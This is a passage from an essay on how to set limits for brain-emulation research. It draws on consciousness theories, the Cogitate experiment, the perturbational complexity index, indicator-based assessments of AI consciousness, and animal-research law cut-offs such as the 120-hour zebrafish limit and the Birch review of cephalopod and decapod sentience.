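The second scheme would not work for brain emulation, because it relies on finding out afterwards whether a breach did harm. If a laboratory runs an emulation above the limit and says the emulation felt nothing, there may never be a way to prove otherwise, so a penalty that depended on such proof would deter hardly anyone. The penalty would have to be for crossing the limit itself, as it is for embryos in UK law. The public might accept this more easily than Schauer feared, since the laboratory couldn't prove that its breach was harmless either.

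Even so, following the rule can still lead to wrong decisions. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander calls the divergence between a rule and the reasons for it "the gap". In *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, Hurd (2018) says the gap seems impossible to eliminate, but offers reasons to think it might yet be closed.

A partial remedy is to allow exceptions to a rule for very strong reasons but not for ordinary good ones, which is how Schauer thinks American law treats most of its rules. The official checks briefly for anything extraordinary and otherwise applies the rule. In emulation research, someone outside the laboratory would need to decide on these exceptions, because a team about to lose five years' work is likely to see its own reasons for continuing as extraordinary.

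### Why a conspicuous number is easier to hold

Rules can also help people coordinate. Alexander (2005), in *Introduction to the Symposium on the Rationality of Rule-Following*, says that standards lead to coordination failures and errors, and that rules solve both problems. The instruction "do what is reasonable" is little help if each person has to predict what the others will consider reasonable.

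The economist Thomas Schelling showed how people can coordinate without any agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people in New Haven, Connecticut, where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not fixed a place and couldn't communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them would have gone at noon. The booth stood out to people who usually arrived in New York by train, and each could expect the other person to think of it too, even though it has no special merit as a meeting place. A solution that stands out in this way is now called a focal point.

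Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. The main powers did not use poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. He observed that enemies can both recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, but to allow some gas they would have to settle how much, where and against whom. If one side had used a little, the two sides would have had no obvious next place to stop.

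Holding a limit on research is partly a coordination problem. A journal editor who refuses to publish an experiment may lose it to a rival journal unless the rival also refuses. A funder that withdraws its money achieves little if another funder steps in. Editors and funders are more willing to act when they expect others to object at the same point. If some would object at fourteen days, some at sixteen and some at twenty, a laboratory that stops at day fifteen will face only some of these objections, and it can fairly say that even its critics disagree about where the limit is.

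Fourteen days suits this purpose well because it is exactly two weeks and many countries already have it in law, so a scientist in one of them can expect a scientist in another to know it. A critic may have an equally good moral argument for sixteen days, but he has to persuade everyone to move to sixteen rather than fifteen or seventeen. So a number that was arbitrary when the committee chose it can be worth defending once people rely on it, and Warnock's fear of a slide has some basis.

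A focal point does not guarantee compliance. Schelling's two travellers both wanted to meet, but a laboratory that expects to gain by crossing a line may know exactly where the line is and cross it anyway. A conspicuous number helps everyone else notice at once and respond together, but they must still be willing to act.

Brain emulation needs a widely known limit more than embryo research did, because laboratories in several countries could be working on it without any common law. The field does not yet have a number that everyone knows. A limit of 830,000 neurons would be no harder to check than a limit of a million, but hardly anyone would remember it, and few would notice if a laboratory went slightly over. A round number would work better, and a familiar boundary, such as the step from insects to mammals, might work better still. For any of these to work as well as the fourteen-day limit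 on embryo research, funders and journals would first have to announce it and keep to it until researchers expected it of one another.

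## What a threshold based on a theory of consciousness would require

No neuron count yet has the standing that fourteen days has in embryo research. A regulator could instead start from a theory of when experience begins and turn it into a limit. That would take:

- a theory of which systems have experiences
- a measurement derived from the theory
- a cut-off on that measurement
- a reason to trust the cut-off in a system that cannot report what it feels.

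Medicine can meet the last requirement because many patients wake up and say whether they felt anything. An emulated mouse can't tell us what it felt. An emulated person could talk, but its makers would have built it to behave as the original did, so it would complain of pain in the same circumstances whether or not it felt any.

Most theories are about consciousness, which means having any experience at all. Sentience is narrower because it involves feeling good or bad, and somebody looking at a grey wall is conscious but may feel neither. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) note in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that sentience requires consciousness on either of the usual definitions. A threshold that stopped research before an emulation became conscious would therefore prevent suffering too, but it would be stricter than necessary for that purpose, since it would also rule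 out emulations that were conscious but never felt good or bad.

### What the main theories imply for an emulation

PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that a 2022 review listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and that a 2024 count with looser criteria found more than 200. A few of these theories are enough to show how widely their implications for emulation differ.

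According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, planning and speech can all use it at once. An accurate emulation of a mouse's brain would reproduce any broadcasting that occurs there. Whether that is enough for experience is an open question, even for people who work on the theory. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) notes in its survey of expert opinion that Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider described processes associated with consciousness that machines could carry out, but took no position on whether those processes are sufficient for consciousness.

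Recurrent processing theory would set a lower threshold. It holds that feedback loops within the sensory areas of the cortex make the information there conscious, even if it goes no further. Emulating only a mouse's visual cortex might then create visual experience, though perhaps nothing in the model could make that experience unpleasant. Higher-order theories are more demanding because they also require the brain to represent its own states. To see red consciously, for example, a brain must both register red and represent that it is seeing red. Few people would expect a fly's brain to do this, and whether a mouse's does is debatable.

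*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) describes Björn Merker's proposal that the core of the conscious state lies in the upper brainstem and neighbouring structures, which combine a map of the body with its possible actions and most pressing needs. On his view, the cortex supplies much of the content. Others have made similar arguments about insects. If these arguments are right, a complete fly emulation could be conscious while a much larger emulation of mouse cortex, with no brainstem, was not. A limit on the number of neurons would nevertheless restrict the mouse emulation first.

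An emulation could be conscious under all of these theories if computational functionalism is true. Integrated information theory, devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, differs because it is based on the physical causes and effects inside a system and disregards the program. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly the degree to which the parts of a system affect one another as a single whole. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three tiny networks, each made of three on-off units. Every network counts incoming signals and produces an output after the eighth. All three step through the same sequence of overall states, but their units are connected differently. One network forms an integrated whole with a high Φ, while another divides into two smaller systems and has a Φ of zero as a whole.

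Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply the same reasoning to a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. They argue that simulating a conscious brain does not create consciousness, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. The computer, as a physical object, has its own Φ, but they suspect that it would break down into many small systems with low values, because each circuit element connects to so few others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that this holds regardless of the software, and that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as people are. A regulator who accepted the theory would have to inspect the chips, because a laboratory could run any emulation on ordinary servers and then create a conscious being by moving the same model to hardware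 wired like a brain.

*Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines biological naturalism as the view that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate. On this view, neither machine can be conscious, and no electronic emulation can reach the threshold, however accurate it becomes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses the view at length in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

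The table applies each view to three imaginary projects. The verdicts for the first four views assume that functionalism is true. Most verdicts are inferences from what each theory requires, since few theorists have assessed particular emulations.

| View | What consciousness requires | Whole mouse brain, ordinary computer | Whole fly brain, ordinary computer | Whole mouse brain, chip wired like a brain |
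|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Wide broadcasting of information | Yes, if mice have a workspace | Doubtful | Yes, if mice have a workspace |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback loops in sensory areas | Yes | Unclear, as flies have no cortex | Yes |
| Higher-order | Representing one's own states | Only if mice do this | Probably not | Only if mice do this |
| Midbrain | A centre that combines body, needs and actions | Yes | Yes, if insects have an equivalent | Yes |
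| Integrated information | A physically integrated system | No | No | Probably |
| Biological naturalism | A living substrate | No | No | No |

Other positions fall between these. Campero and colleagues sort fourteen challenges to digital consciousness by how much each would rule out. If consciousness needs analogue processing, digital computers are excluded, but chips that imitate neurons more directly may not be. If correct timing is part of the computation, an emulation might feel something on a fast machine but nothing when the same program runs at a hundredth of natural speed.

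The "yes" and "no" entries in the mouse column differ because of disagreement about whether a computer can have experiences. Data about mice cannot settle that disagreement, though better data could settle whether a mouse has a workspace.

### The Cogitate experiment

The most thorough attempt to choose between theories so far is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, included supporters of both theories, but researchers committed to neither collected and analysed the data.

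The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few specified targets, which let the researchers separate seeing a picture from responding to it. Brain scanners measured blood flow in 120 participants and magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

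Supporters of integrated information theory expect conscious content at the back of the cortex, whereas workspace theorists consider the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, essential. Software analysing recordings from the implanted electrodes could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the brain and about 70% using prefrontal activity, which was consistent with both theories. But in these recordings, the direction a face was pointing, which participants could plainly see, was detectable only at the back. The magnetic recordings contained a faint prefrontal trace of it, which may have leaked from elsewhere in the brain.

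The researchers also asked what keeps an experience going. Integrated information theory predicts activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture is visible. Electrodes detected this sustained activity, but at only 25 of 657 sites. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. The first burst was strong, but in the main analysis none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the expected pair. Weak equipment is unlikely to explain this, because electrodes elsewhere detected responses when the picture vanished.

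Integrated information theory did worst on its prediction about connections, which is that areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised throughout an experience. The researchers found only brief synchrony, but they had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. An exploratory analysis using another measure of connection gave the workspace theory some support.

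The consortium declined to name a winner, and each side interpreted the data differently. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the theories' claims about human anatomy because the mathematical or computational core of each is difficult to test directly. Supporters can therefore revise the anatomy and keep the core, for example by moving the workspace to another part of the brain. Several of the predictions also follow from other theories. Recurrent processing theorists expect conscious content at the back of the brain too, so finding it there does little to decide between their theory and integrated information theory.

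The experiment has a more basic limitation for setting a threshold on emulation, because every participant was a living human looking at a picture. Even a decisive result would have left open whether a computer that copied the brain area favoured by the winning theory would see anything. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice, which might help answer the question for animals but not for computers.

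The experiments also have little to do with suffering. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined a selection of studies relevant to the theories and found none that used pleasant or unpleasant content by their standard criteria. By their loosest criteria, four out of thirty publications did. A theory could therefore do very well in tests with faces and letters without anyone knowing how well it predicts pain.

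### A measure with a cut-off

A regulator might not need the right theory if some measurement worked well in practice. The best candidate is the perturbational complexity index, which Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. It grew out of the idea that a conscious brain is both integrated, with its parts affecting one another, and differentiated, with those parts doing different things. Doctors compute it as follows:

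1. A magnetic coil against the head sends a pulse into the cortex, while electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next 300 milliseconds. The doctors repeat this many times and average the recordings.
2. Software estimates which places in the cortex responded significantly, and when. The result is a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment, containing a 1 for a response and a 0 for none.
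3. A compression algorithm, a relative of the ones that shrink computer files, measures how much distinct information the grid contains.
4. The doctors adjust that figure for the proportion of 1s in the grid, which gives the index.

In deep sleep, a weak pulse causes a brief local response, so the grid is nearly all zeros and compresses to almost nothing. A stronger pulse sets off a wave across the whole cortex, but the regions all respond in much the same way, so the grid is repetitive and still compresses well. When the person is awake, the pulse sets off different responses in different places at different times, so the grid is much less repetitive and compresses less.

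Casali and colleagues measured the index in 32 healthy people who were awake and got values between 0.44 and 0.67, wherever on the head they aimed the coil. In deep sleep or under one of three anaesthetics, the values were between 0.12 and 0.31.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues then looked for the best cut-off for the index. Their benchmark group was 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious. It included people who had been dreaming or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that leaves patients unresponsive but often with vivid experiences. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error.

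The team next applied that cut-off to patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 who were minimally conscious, showing slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above it. So did 9 of the 43 patients in a vegetative state, who showed no such signs. These 9 may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have misclassified them.

Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, used the same cut-off on a new group in Moscow. It picked out 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 who seemed wholly unresponsive. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the researchers had no information on the fourth.

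For human patients, the index comes close to meeting the requirements for a threshold. It has a theoretical rationale, follows a set procedure and produces a single number that has been checked against people's own reports. Researchers have suggested similar tests for neural organoids, which are small tissues grown from stem cells that mimic parts of a developing brain.

### Why 0.31 means little in a simulation

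Researchers have already calculated versions of the index for simulated brains. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (Sacha, Tesler and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the human cortex built to study how anaesthetics work. The model uses equations for the average activity in each of 68 regions and doesn't simulate individual neurons. When the researchers stimulated one region, the disturbance spread widely if the model's settings imitated wakefulness, and died out quickly if they imitated sleep or anaesthesia. Across 60 runs in each condition, the index was clearly higher with the wakefulness settings.

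If a model like this scored above 0.31, the cut-off, taken literally, would imply that a fairly simple research tool was as conscious as a dreaming person. It is much easier to believe that a model can copy the pattern of a waking brain's response without having any experience.

A simulation's score may not be on the same scale as the 0.31 cut-off used for patients. In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) simulated 84 brain regions and divided the complexity of activity after a stimulus by its complexity without one. They measured complexity over ten seconds instead of 300 milliseconds. With the best settings, the ratio reached about five. On that scale, 0.31 would mean that the stimulus had cut complexity by more than two-thirds, which is unrelated to what 0.31 means for patients. A laboratory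 with a full emulation would have even more choices about how to calculate the score, because it could record every simulated neuron instead of using a few dozen electrodes, and it could look for choices that gave a low score if it wanted one.

Standardising the method would fix the scale but leave a deeper problem, which Florentin Koch (2026) analyses in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*. He sets out how evidence should change a belief that an artificial system is conscious:

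odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if conscious) ÷ P(evidence if not conscious)

In the benchmark group, the index was high in all the conscious conditions and none of the unconscious ones. A high reading is therefore far more likely with consciousness than without it, which makes it strong evidence. For an artificial system, nobody knows how likely a high reading is in either case, because nobody has independently established whether any group of machines is conscious.

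The test will probably provide almost no evidence about whether an emulation is conscious, because the emulation's makers want it to respond to a pulse as the original brain would. If they succeed, a copy of a waking mouse's brain will have a high index whether functionalism is true and the copy feels, or functionalism is false and it doesn't. The probability of a high index is close to 1 in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1. Somebody who gave the emulation a 20% chance of being conscious before the test should still give it about 20% afterwards.

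People who already accept functionalism could still use the index to check whether an emulation was in a state like waking or a state like deep anaesthesia, and perhaps to keep it in the second. Tononi, who helped to develop the index, could not use it this way for an emulation on an ordinary computer, because his theory implies that the emulation is unconscious whatever its score.

Florentin Koch proposes testing indicators of consciousness in gradual steps from brains to machines. Researchers could compare living tissue, hybrids of tissue and electronics, brain-like chips and digital simulations, changing the material, the wiring or the timing, and see whether different indicators continue to agree. If the indicators stopped agreeing, researchers would have reason to distrust them in machines. Koch says continued agreement would remove one reason for doubt but would not show that any of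 the machines was conscious.

### Scoring a system against several theories

Another approach draws on several theories rather than relying on one theory or one number. In 2023 the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long led a report on consciousness in AI, which Simon and Long (2023) summarise in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*. The report used what each of several scientific theories requires to compile a list of features to look for, called indicators. One, from global workspace theory, is a workspace of limited capacity that makes its contents available to the rest of the system. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the report drew 14 indicators from five theories. The report concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators.

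Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025) present the method more formally in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*. An assessor uses the indicators to adjust their credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that a particular system is conscious. The more indicators a system has, and the more plausible the theories behind them, the higher the credence should be. The updated method can also include theories that reject functionalism.

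This is a sensible way to organise an argument, but using it as a threshold leaves a great deal to judgement. Assessors must choose which theories to include and how much to believe each. They must decide whether a system has a given feature or only something that resembles it. They must also judge how far the indicators are independent, since five features that always occur together are not five separate pieces of evidence. And they need a starting credence before they look at any indicator.

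The method has a further weakness when applied to brain emulation. A good copy of a mouse brain will have nearly all the functional indicators that a mouse has, because the project aims to copy them. The assessor's conclusion will then depend on how confident she already was in functionalism, which the list does not address. The method is more informative for partial or faulty emulations, where it is unclear which functions the copy has preserved.

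The *Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), by Derek Shiller and colleagues, calculates probabilities from experts' judgements. Florentin Koch accepts that its results may follow consistently from what the experts put in. But a weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" is calibrated only if it rains on about 30% of the days that get that forecast, and nobody can run that check on probabilities of machine consciousness.

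Experts also start with very different credences. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports that David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25% in 2023, while in 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI systems were already conscious. Biological naturalists think conscious AI is impossible on present hardware. A regulator could therefore get very different credences for the same emulation by choosing different people for its panel. It can't administer a threshold of this kind unless the law also specifies whose credences count.

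### A gate that closes at 10%

Suppose a regulator appoints a panel anyway and forbids any emulation with at least a 10% chance of being sentient. A laboratory applies to run a complete emulation of a fly. The figures in this example are invented.

For each view of consciousness, the panel multiplies its credence in the view by the chance that the fly emulation is sentient if that view is true, and then adds up the results. Only one view on its list counts flies, a midbrain-style account that the panel takes to apply to software as well as to living insects. The panel gives it a credence of 30%. The other views share the remaining 70%, and on all of them the emulation feels nothing. The chance of sentience is

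0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30

This is three times the limit, so the gate closes. A year later, a new study casts doubt on the argument about insects, and the panel cuts its credence in that account to 8%. This lowers the chance of sentience to 0.08, so the gate reopens. The laboratory may now run the same fly emulation only because the panel has become less confident in a theory.

A limit based on sentience is supposed to respond to evidence, so this isn't a fault in itself. The trouble is how finely the panel has to judge. Suppose one member says that the other views are not quite so definite and leave a 3% chance that the emulation feels something. The total becomes

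0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.03 = 0.1076

or nearly 11%, and the gate stays shut. Whether the project goes ahead depends on whether a number that nobody can check is zero or three in a hundred.

The 10% limit doesn't come from any theory of consciousness either. It reflects how much risk of causing suffering the regulator will accept, which ought to depend on how many emulations there will be and what will happen to them. If a laboratory runs a million identical copies of an emulation with a 9% chance of sentience, and the doubt is about the theory, then most likely none of the copies is sentient, but there is a 9% chance that all of them are. A limit based only on the probability for one copy would still allow the laboratory to run all million.

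### Acting while the theories disagree

Even so, weighting theories by credence is better than choosing one. A regulator who adopted integrated information theory would leave every emulation on ordinary computers unprotected, and one who adopted a midbrain account might stop work on flies unnecessarily. Campero and colleagues, who disagree among themselves about the objections they survey, recommend spreading belief across the possibilities. They add that digital consciousness deserves attention as long as some credence in it remains after accounting for the objections. This advice helps in deciding what to worry about, but it is less useful for deciding when to stop an experiment, because nearly everyone will have some credence left.

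Schwitzgebel and his fellow philosopher Mara Garza suggest avoiding such estimates by not making artificial beings whose moral status is unclear. In their view, developers should make only systems that plainly do not matter morally, or systems that plainly do and that people are ready to treat accordingly. A mistake about a doubtful case could be very bad, because people might mistreat a being that can suffer or sacrifice real human interests for a machine that feels nothing.

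Under this advice, the regulator asks whether informed people disagree about an emulation's sentience, which is far easier to answer than whether the emulation is sentient. But the regulator still has to decide whose disagreement counts. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige mention accounts that extend sentience to single cells, and if those counted, the sentience of almost every emulation would be in doubt.

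The advice also suits designers of new systems better than people copying existing ones. A company building a household robot can leave out anything that resembles pain, but a team emulating a mouse has to reproduce the brain as it is, and the emulation is incomplete without the circuits for pain. The doubt about sentience also extends beyond a few borderline cases. While people disagree about functionalism, even a perfect emulation of a human being has an uncertain status, so following the advice strictly would rule out emulating either people or mice.

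A regulator who found that too strict could leave the doubt about hardware out of the threshold and consider only the original animal. Sandberg's principle of treating an emulation as if it had the mental properties of its original works this way, and Jonathan Birch's precautionary framework offers another way to act before the science is settled. The regulator would then have to decide which animals can suffer. That is still hard, but the evidence comes from living creatures, and a legislature can write its answer as a list of species that anyone can check.

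## Countable stand-ins for sentience in animal research law

Animal research law already works from lists of this kind. The European Union's Directive 2010/63 and the UK's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* are meant to limit the suffering of laboratory animals. Inspectors check what kind of animal is being used and how far it has developed, so they never have to decide whether that particular animal can suffer. A painful experiment needs a licence if the animal falls within these limits, but usually not if it is younger or unlisted. The limits would directly affect brain emulation research if emulated animals received the same protection as the species they emulate.

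The limits originated when the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) at what stage a fetus or embryo becomes able to experience pain or distress. According to Campbell, Mellor and Sandøe (2014), in *How should the welfare of fetal and neurologically immature postnatal animals*, EFSA's 2005 report put the risk at the last third of development for mammals. For fish, amphibians, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and decapods (crabs, lobsters and shrimps), it put the risk at the point where the animal can feed itself. *Newcastle consensus meeting on carbon dioxide euthanasia of laboratory animals* reports that the Royal Society complained that EFSA's report had in places ignored objective scientific data. The directive nevertheless adopted most of EFSA's answer, though it left out decapods.

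### The last third of gestation

The directive covers fetal mammals from the last third of their normal development because, according to its preamble, fetuses at this stage are at "increased risk" of pain, suffering and distress. UK law used to protect them from halfway through gestation. To match the directive, *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* replaced "half" with "two-thirds of", which gave researchers a longer unregulated period. New Zealand still uses the halfway point.

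A laboratory that knows when its animals mated can calculate when protection will start without examining the fetus. Protection starts around day 15 of a rat's pregnancy, which lasts about 22 days, and around day 98 of a sheep's, which lasts about 147 days.

The count can't be used without a starting date. *Slaughter of pregnant cattle in German abattoirs* reports that slaughterhouse staff can rarely determine what percentage of gestation has passed. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing* (More, Bicout and colleagues, 2017), written for EFSA, suggests judging a dead fetus's age by features such as its hair. But it found such signs less reliable at the boundary between two stages, where they are needed to apply a legal limit, than in the middle of a stage.

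A single fraction also suits some mammals much better than others, because mammals are born at very different stages of brain development. On one account that Campbell and colleagues describe, an animal can't be conscious until working connections link its cortex to the lower parts of its brain. Lambs have these connections some weeks before birth, rats not until days or weeks after, and marsupials not until months after. The connections begin to form in pigs at about day 56, roughly halfway through gestation, according to *Pregnant Pigs at Slaughter*. If this account is right, the law protects rat fetuses that cannot feel anything.

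The last-third cutoff may protect lambs too early as well. More and colleagues judged it 90–100% likely that livestock fetuses in the last third of pregnancy have the structures needed for pain, but 66–99% likely that inhibition of the brain keeps them from perceiving anything consciously. But if Merker is right that the upper brainstem can support consciousness, feeling could start before the cortex is connected. Campbell and colleagues say that in that case, protecting even the last half of pregnancy would not be enough for animals like lambs. The cutoff is therefore a compromise between theories of consciousness as well as between species.

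An age limit also has to cover early harm that the animal feels later. Otherwise a laboratory could operate on a fetus the day before the limit and let it grow up with the damage. *Severity Classification of Laboratory Animal Procedures in Two Belgian Academic Institutions* explains that the directive covers earlier procedures too if the animal will live past the limit and could then suffer from them. The same article notes that the EU's annual statistics count mammals only once they are born, so they don't show how many fetuses laboratories use.

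### Fish that can feed themselves

Both laws protect a fish once it can feed independently. This matters most for the zebrafish, a small tropical species that laboratories use in large numbers. It hatches at about three days old but still lives off its yolk then.

The UK Act protects fish from when they become "capable of independent feeding". *Exploration of novel heterofused 1,2,4-triazine derivative in colorectal cancer*, a drug study that used zebrafish, gives the rationale for treating feeding as a sign of sentience: a larva that hunts is responding to its surroundings with more than simple reflexes, which suggests a nervous system mature enough to control its behaviour. This is a reasonable argument about behaviour in general, but hunting is not evidence of pain in particular. When a larva starts to feed also depends on when its yolk runs low, which has little to do with its brain.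 In *Saltatory ontogeny of fishes and sensitive early life stages for ecotoxicology tests*, larvae that still had yolk preyed on five species of single-celled organisms, and on a strict reading of the Act some of them might already qualify for protection.

Both laws protect fish larvae once they start feeding. Neither mentions five days, which is a convenient proxy for that stage. Norecopa's *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* says that EU law does not define the start of feeding more exactly, and that laboratories commonly use 120 hours after fertilisation for zebrafish. The Home Office, which regulates animal research in Britain, uses the same figure in its *Guidance on the use of Standard Genetically Altered Animal Protocols*, but only for fish reared at 28°C. Applicants whose fish start feeding at a different age must say so.

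A 120-hour limit matches the start of feeding only at the right temperature, because fish develop more slowly in cooler water. Miller (2025) compared zebrafish embryos kept at 26°C and 28°C. By 119 hours, the cooler ones were about 19.8 hours behind in using up their yolk, which suggests that they would also start feeding later. If so, the limit would protect them most of a day before they could feed. Fish in water warmer than 28°C might start feeding before the limit. Genes and local conditions also affect the timing, according to the University of Birmingham's *Ethics and legislation* training material.

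A regulator could reduce the error by publishing a table of hours for each temperature. The table would be longer than a single number, but a technician with a thermometer could still apply it. Testing whether each batch of larvae will eat would follow the wording of the law more closely but take much more work.

In the United States, NIH's *Guidelines for Animal Study Proposals using Zebrafish* (2026) count a zebrafish as an animal from hatching, at about 72 hours, but warn that a newly hatched fish is not at the same stage as a newborn mammal. Older NIH guidance also counted fish from 72 hours but assumed that larvae four to seven days old felt no pain. Researchers could list all of these larvae under a single category of pain and distress, and had to choose a category to suit the procedure only from day eight. Official bodies have drawn lines at three, five and eight days for the same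 species.

### Experiments that stop at 120 hours

Researchers know the limit and plan around it. *Anti–Inflammatory and Antioxidant Properties of the Ethanol Extract of Clerodendrum Cyrtophyllum Turcz* describes experiments on inflamed zebrafish larvae that all ended at 120 hours, and states that they needed no authorisation. In *A novel quinazolinone insulin receptor inhibitor*, a cancer study, researchers injected embryos and larvae between 48 and 120 hours after fertilisation without a licence. They kept the fish at 26°C, so the oldest were probably less developed than their age suggests. The EU's validated test for whether a chemical poisons zebrafish embryos falls outside the directive because it lasts 96 hours, according to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

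These are examples, and nobody appears to have counted how many experiments end this way. Work on fish below the limit needs no licence, so the licensing system has no record of it.

*Diving into drug-screening* explains that EU policy treats zebrafish embryos as a replacement for older animals, or at least a gentler option, because they probably feel less pain or none. A laboratory that stays below the limit by using four-day-old larvae instead of adult fish is doing what the policy encourages, not necessarily evading the law. However, according to *Zebrafish embryos as an alternative to animal experiments*, the more complex measurements require fish that have already hatched. The most informative unlicensed work therefore uses larvae between about 72 and 120 hours old, the most developed fish that the law leaves unprotected. If fish can feel before they start to feed, these are the larvae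 most likely to suffer, and the limit gives researchers a reason to use them.

The Commission once considered closing this gap. A discussion paper proposed lowering the limit for zebrafish from 120 hours to 72, but EARA, an association that campaigns for animal research, and the European Zebrafish Society called its scientific assumptions factually incorrect. EARA reports that the Commission accepted this and kept 120 hours. The two groups may well have been right about the science, but they also had a good deal to lose. Even a small change to a limit is disruptive once researchers have built standard methods around it, and a 72-hour limit would presumably have turned the 96-hour toxicity test into a regulated animal experiment.

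### Listing whole groups of animals

A list of species is easier to check than a stage of development. The UK added one invertebrate, the common octopus, to its research law in 1993. The chairman of the government's advisory committee had written that the evidence was too weak to be certain that cephalopods feel pain, but that the octopus should have the benefit of the doubt. The 2010 directive covered all cephalopods, and its preamble cited "scientific evidence of their ability to experience pain". The UK extended its law to all cephalopods in 2013, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus*, though the law excludes their embryos.

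The UK government later commissioned a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to assess both cephalopods and decapods. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 scientific studies. They asked whether each group of animals has or shows:

1. receptors that detect harmful stimuli
2. brain regions that combine information from different senses
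3. nerve pathways from those receptors to those regions
4. responses to harm that painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals can change
5. trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward
6. flexible protection of an injury, such as guarding or tending a wound
7. learning to link harm with a neutral signal, or learning new ways to avoid it
8. signs of valuing painkillers when injured, such as learning to take them.

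No single criterion proves sentience. A person who touches a hot stove pulls back before feeling any pain, so an animal that pulls back may feel nothing. Birch and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour that needs central processing in the brain. Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish do not convincingly meet any.

For each criterion, the team rated its confidence that the animals met it. "Very high" confidence meant that the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" meant that the team was convinced but had some doubt. The team then graded the overall evidence by how many criteria had high or very high confidence. The counts below come from the team's summary table, and the grades follow from its scheme.

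| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Some |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |
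| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown |

Birch and colleagues call the scheme a rule of thumb and do not apply it mechanically. In their conclusions, they describe the evidence for caridean shrimps as substantial, one grade higher than the count supports.

The counts partly reflect how much scientists have studied each group. In one experiment on pygmy octopuses, an injection of acid caused ongoing activity in the nerves between the arms and the brain, and a local anaesthetic stopped it. Nobody had looked for comparable responses in nautiluses. The team was not confident that any group failed any criterion, so a low count means only that good evidence is missing.

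For that reason they recommended protecting all cephalopods and all decapods. Much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats, but no legislature requires separate proof of sentience for every other mammal species before protecting it. A law that covered true crabs but not lobsters would also confuse people, since few know how zoologists divide the decapods. The wider category is easier to administer, but it includes about 15,000 decapod species, very few of which anyone has tested. In a later update, Schnell and colleagues still described the sentience of nautiluses as unknown.

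### Sentient in one law, unprotected in another

According to LSE's *The science of feeling*, Birch's findings led the government to announce in November 2021 that it would extend welfare protections to both groups. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises cephalopods, decapods and all non-human vertebrates as sentient. It also created the Animal Sentience Committee, which helps Parliament hold ministers to account for how their policies affect these animals. The Act does not license experiments, so laboratories do not need permission under it to work on crabs.

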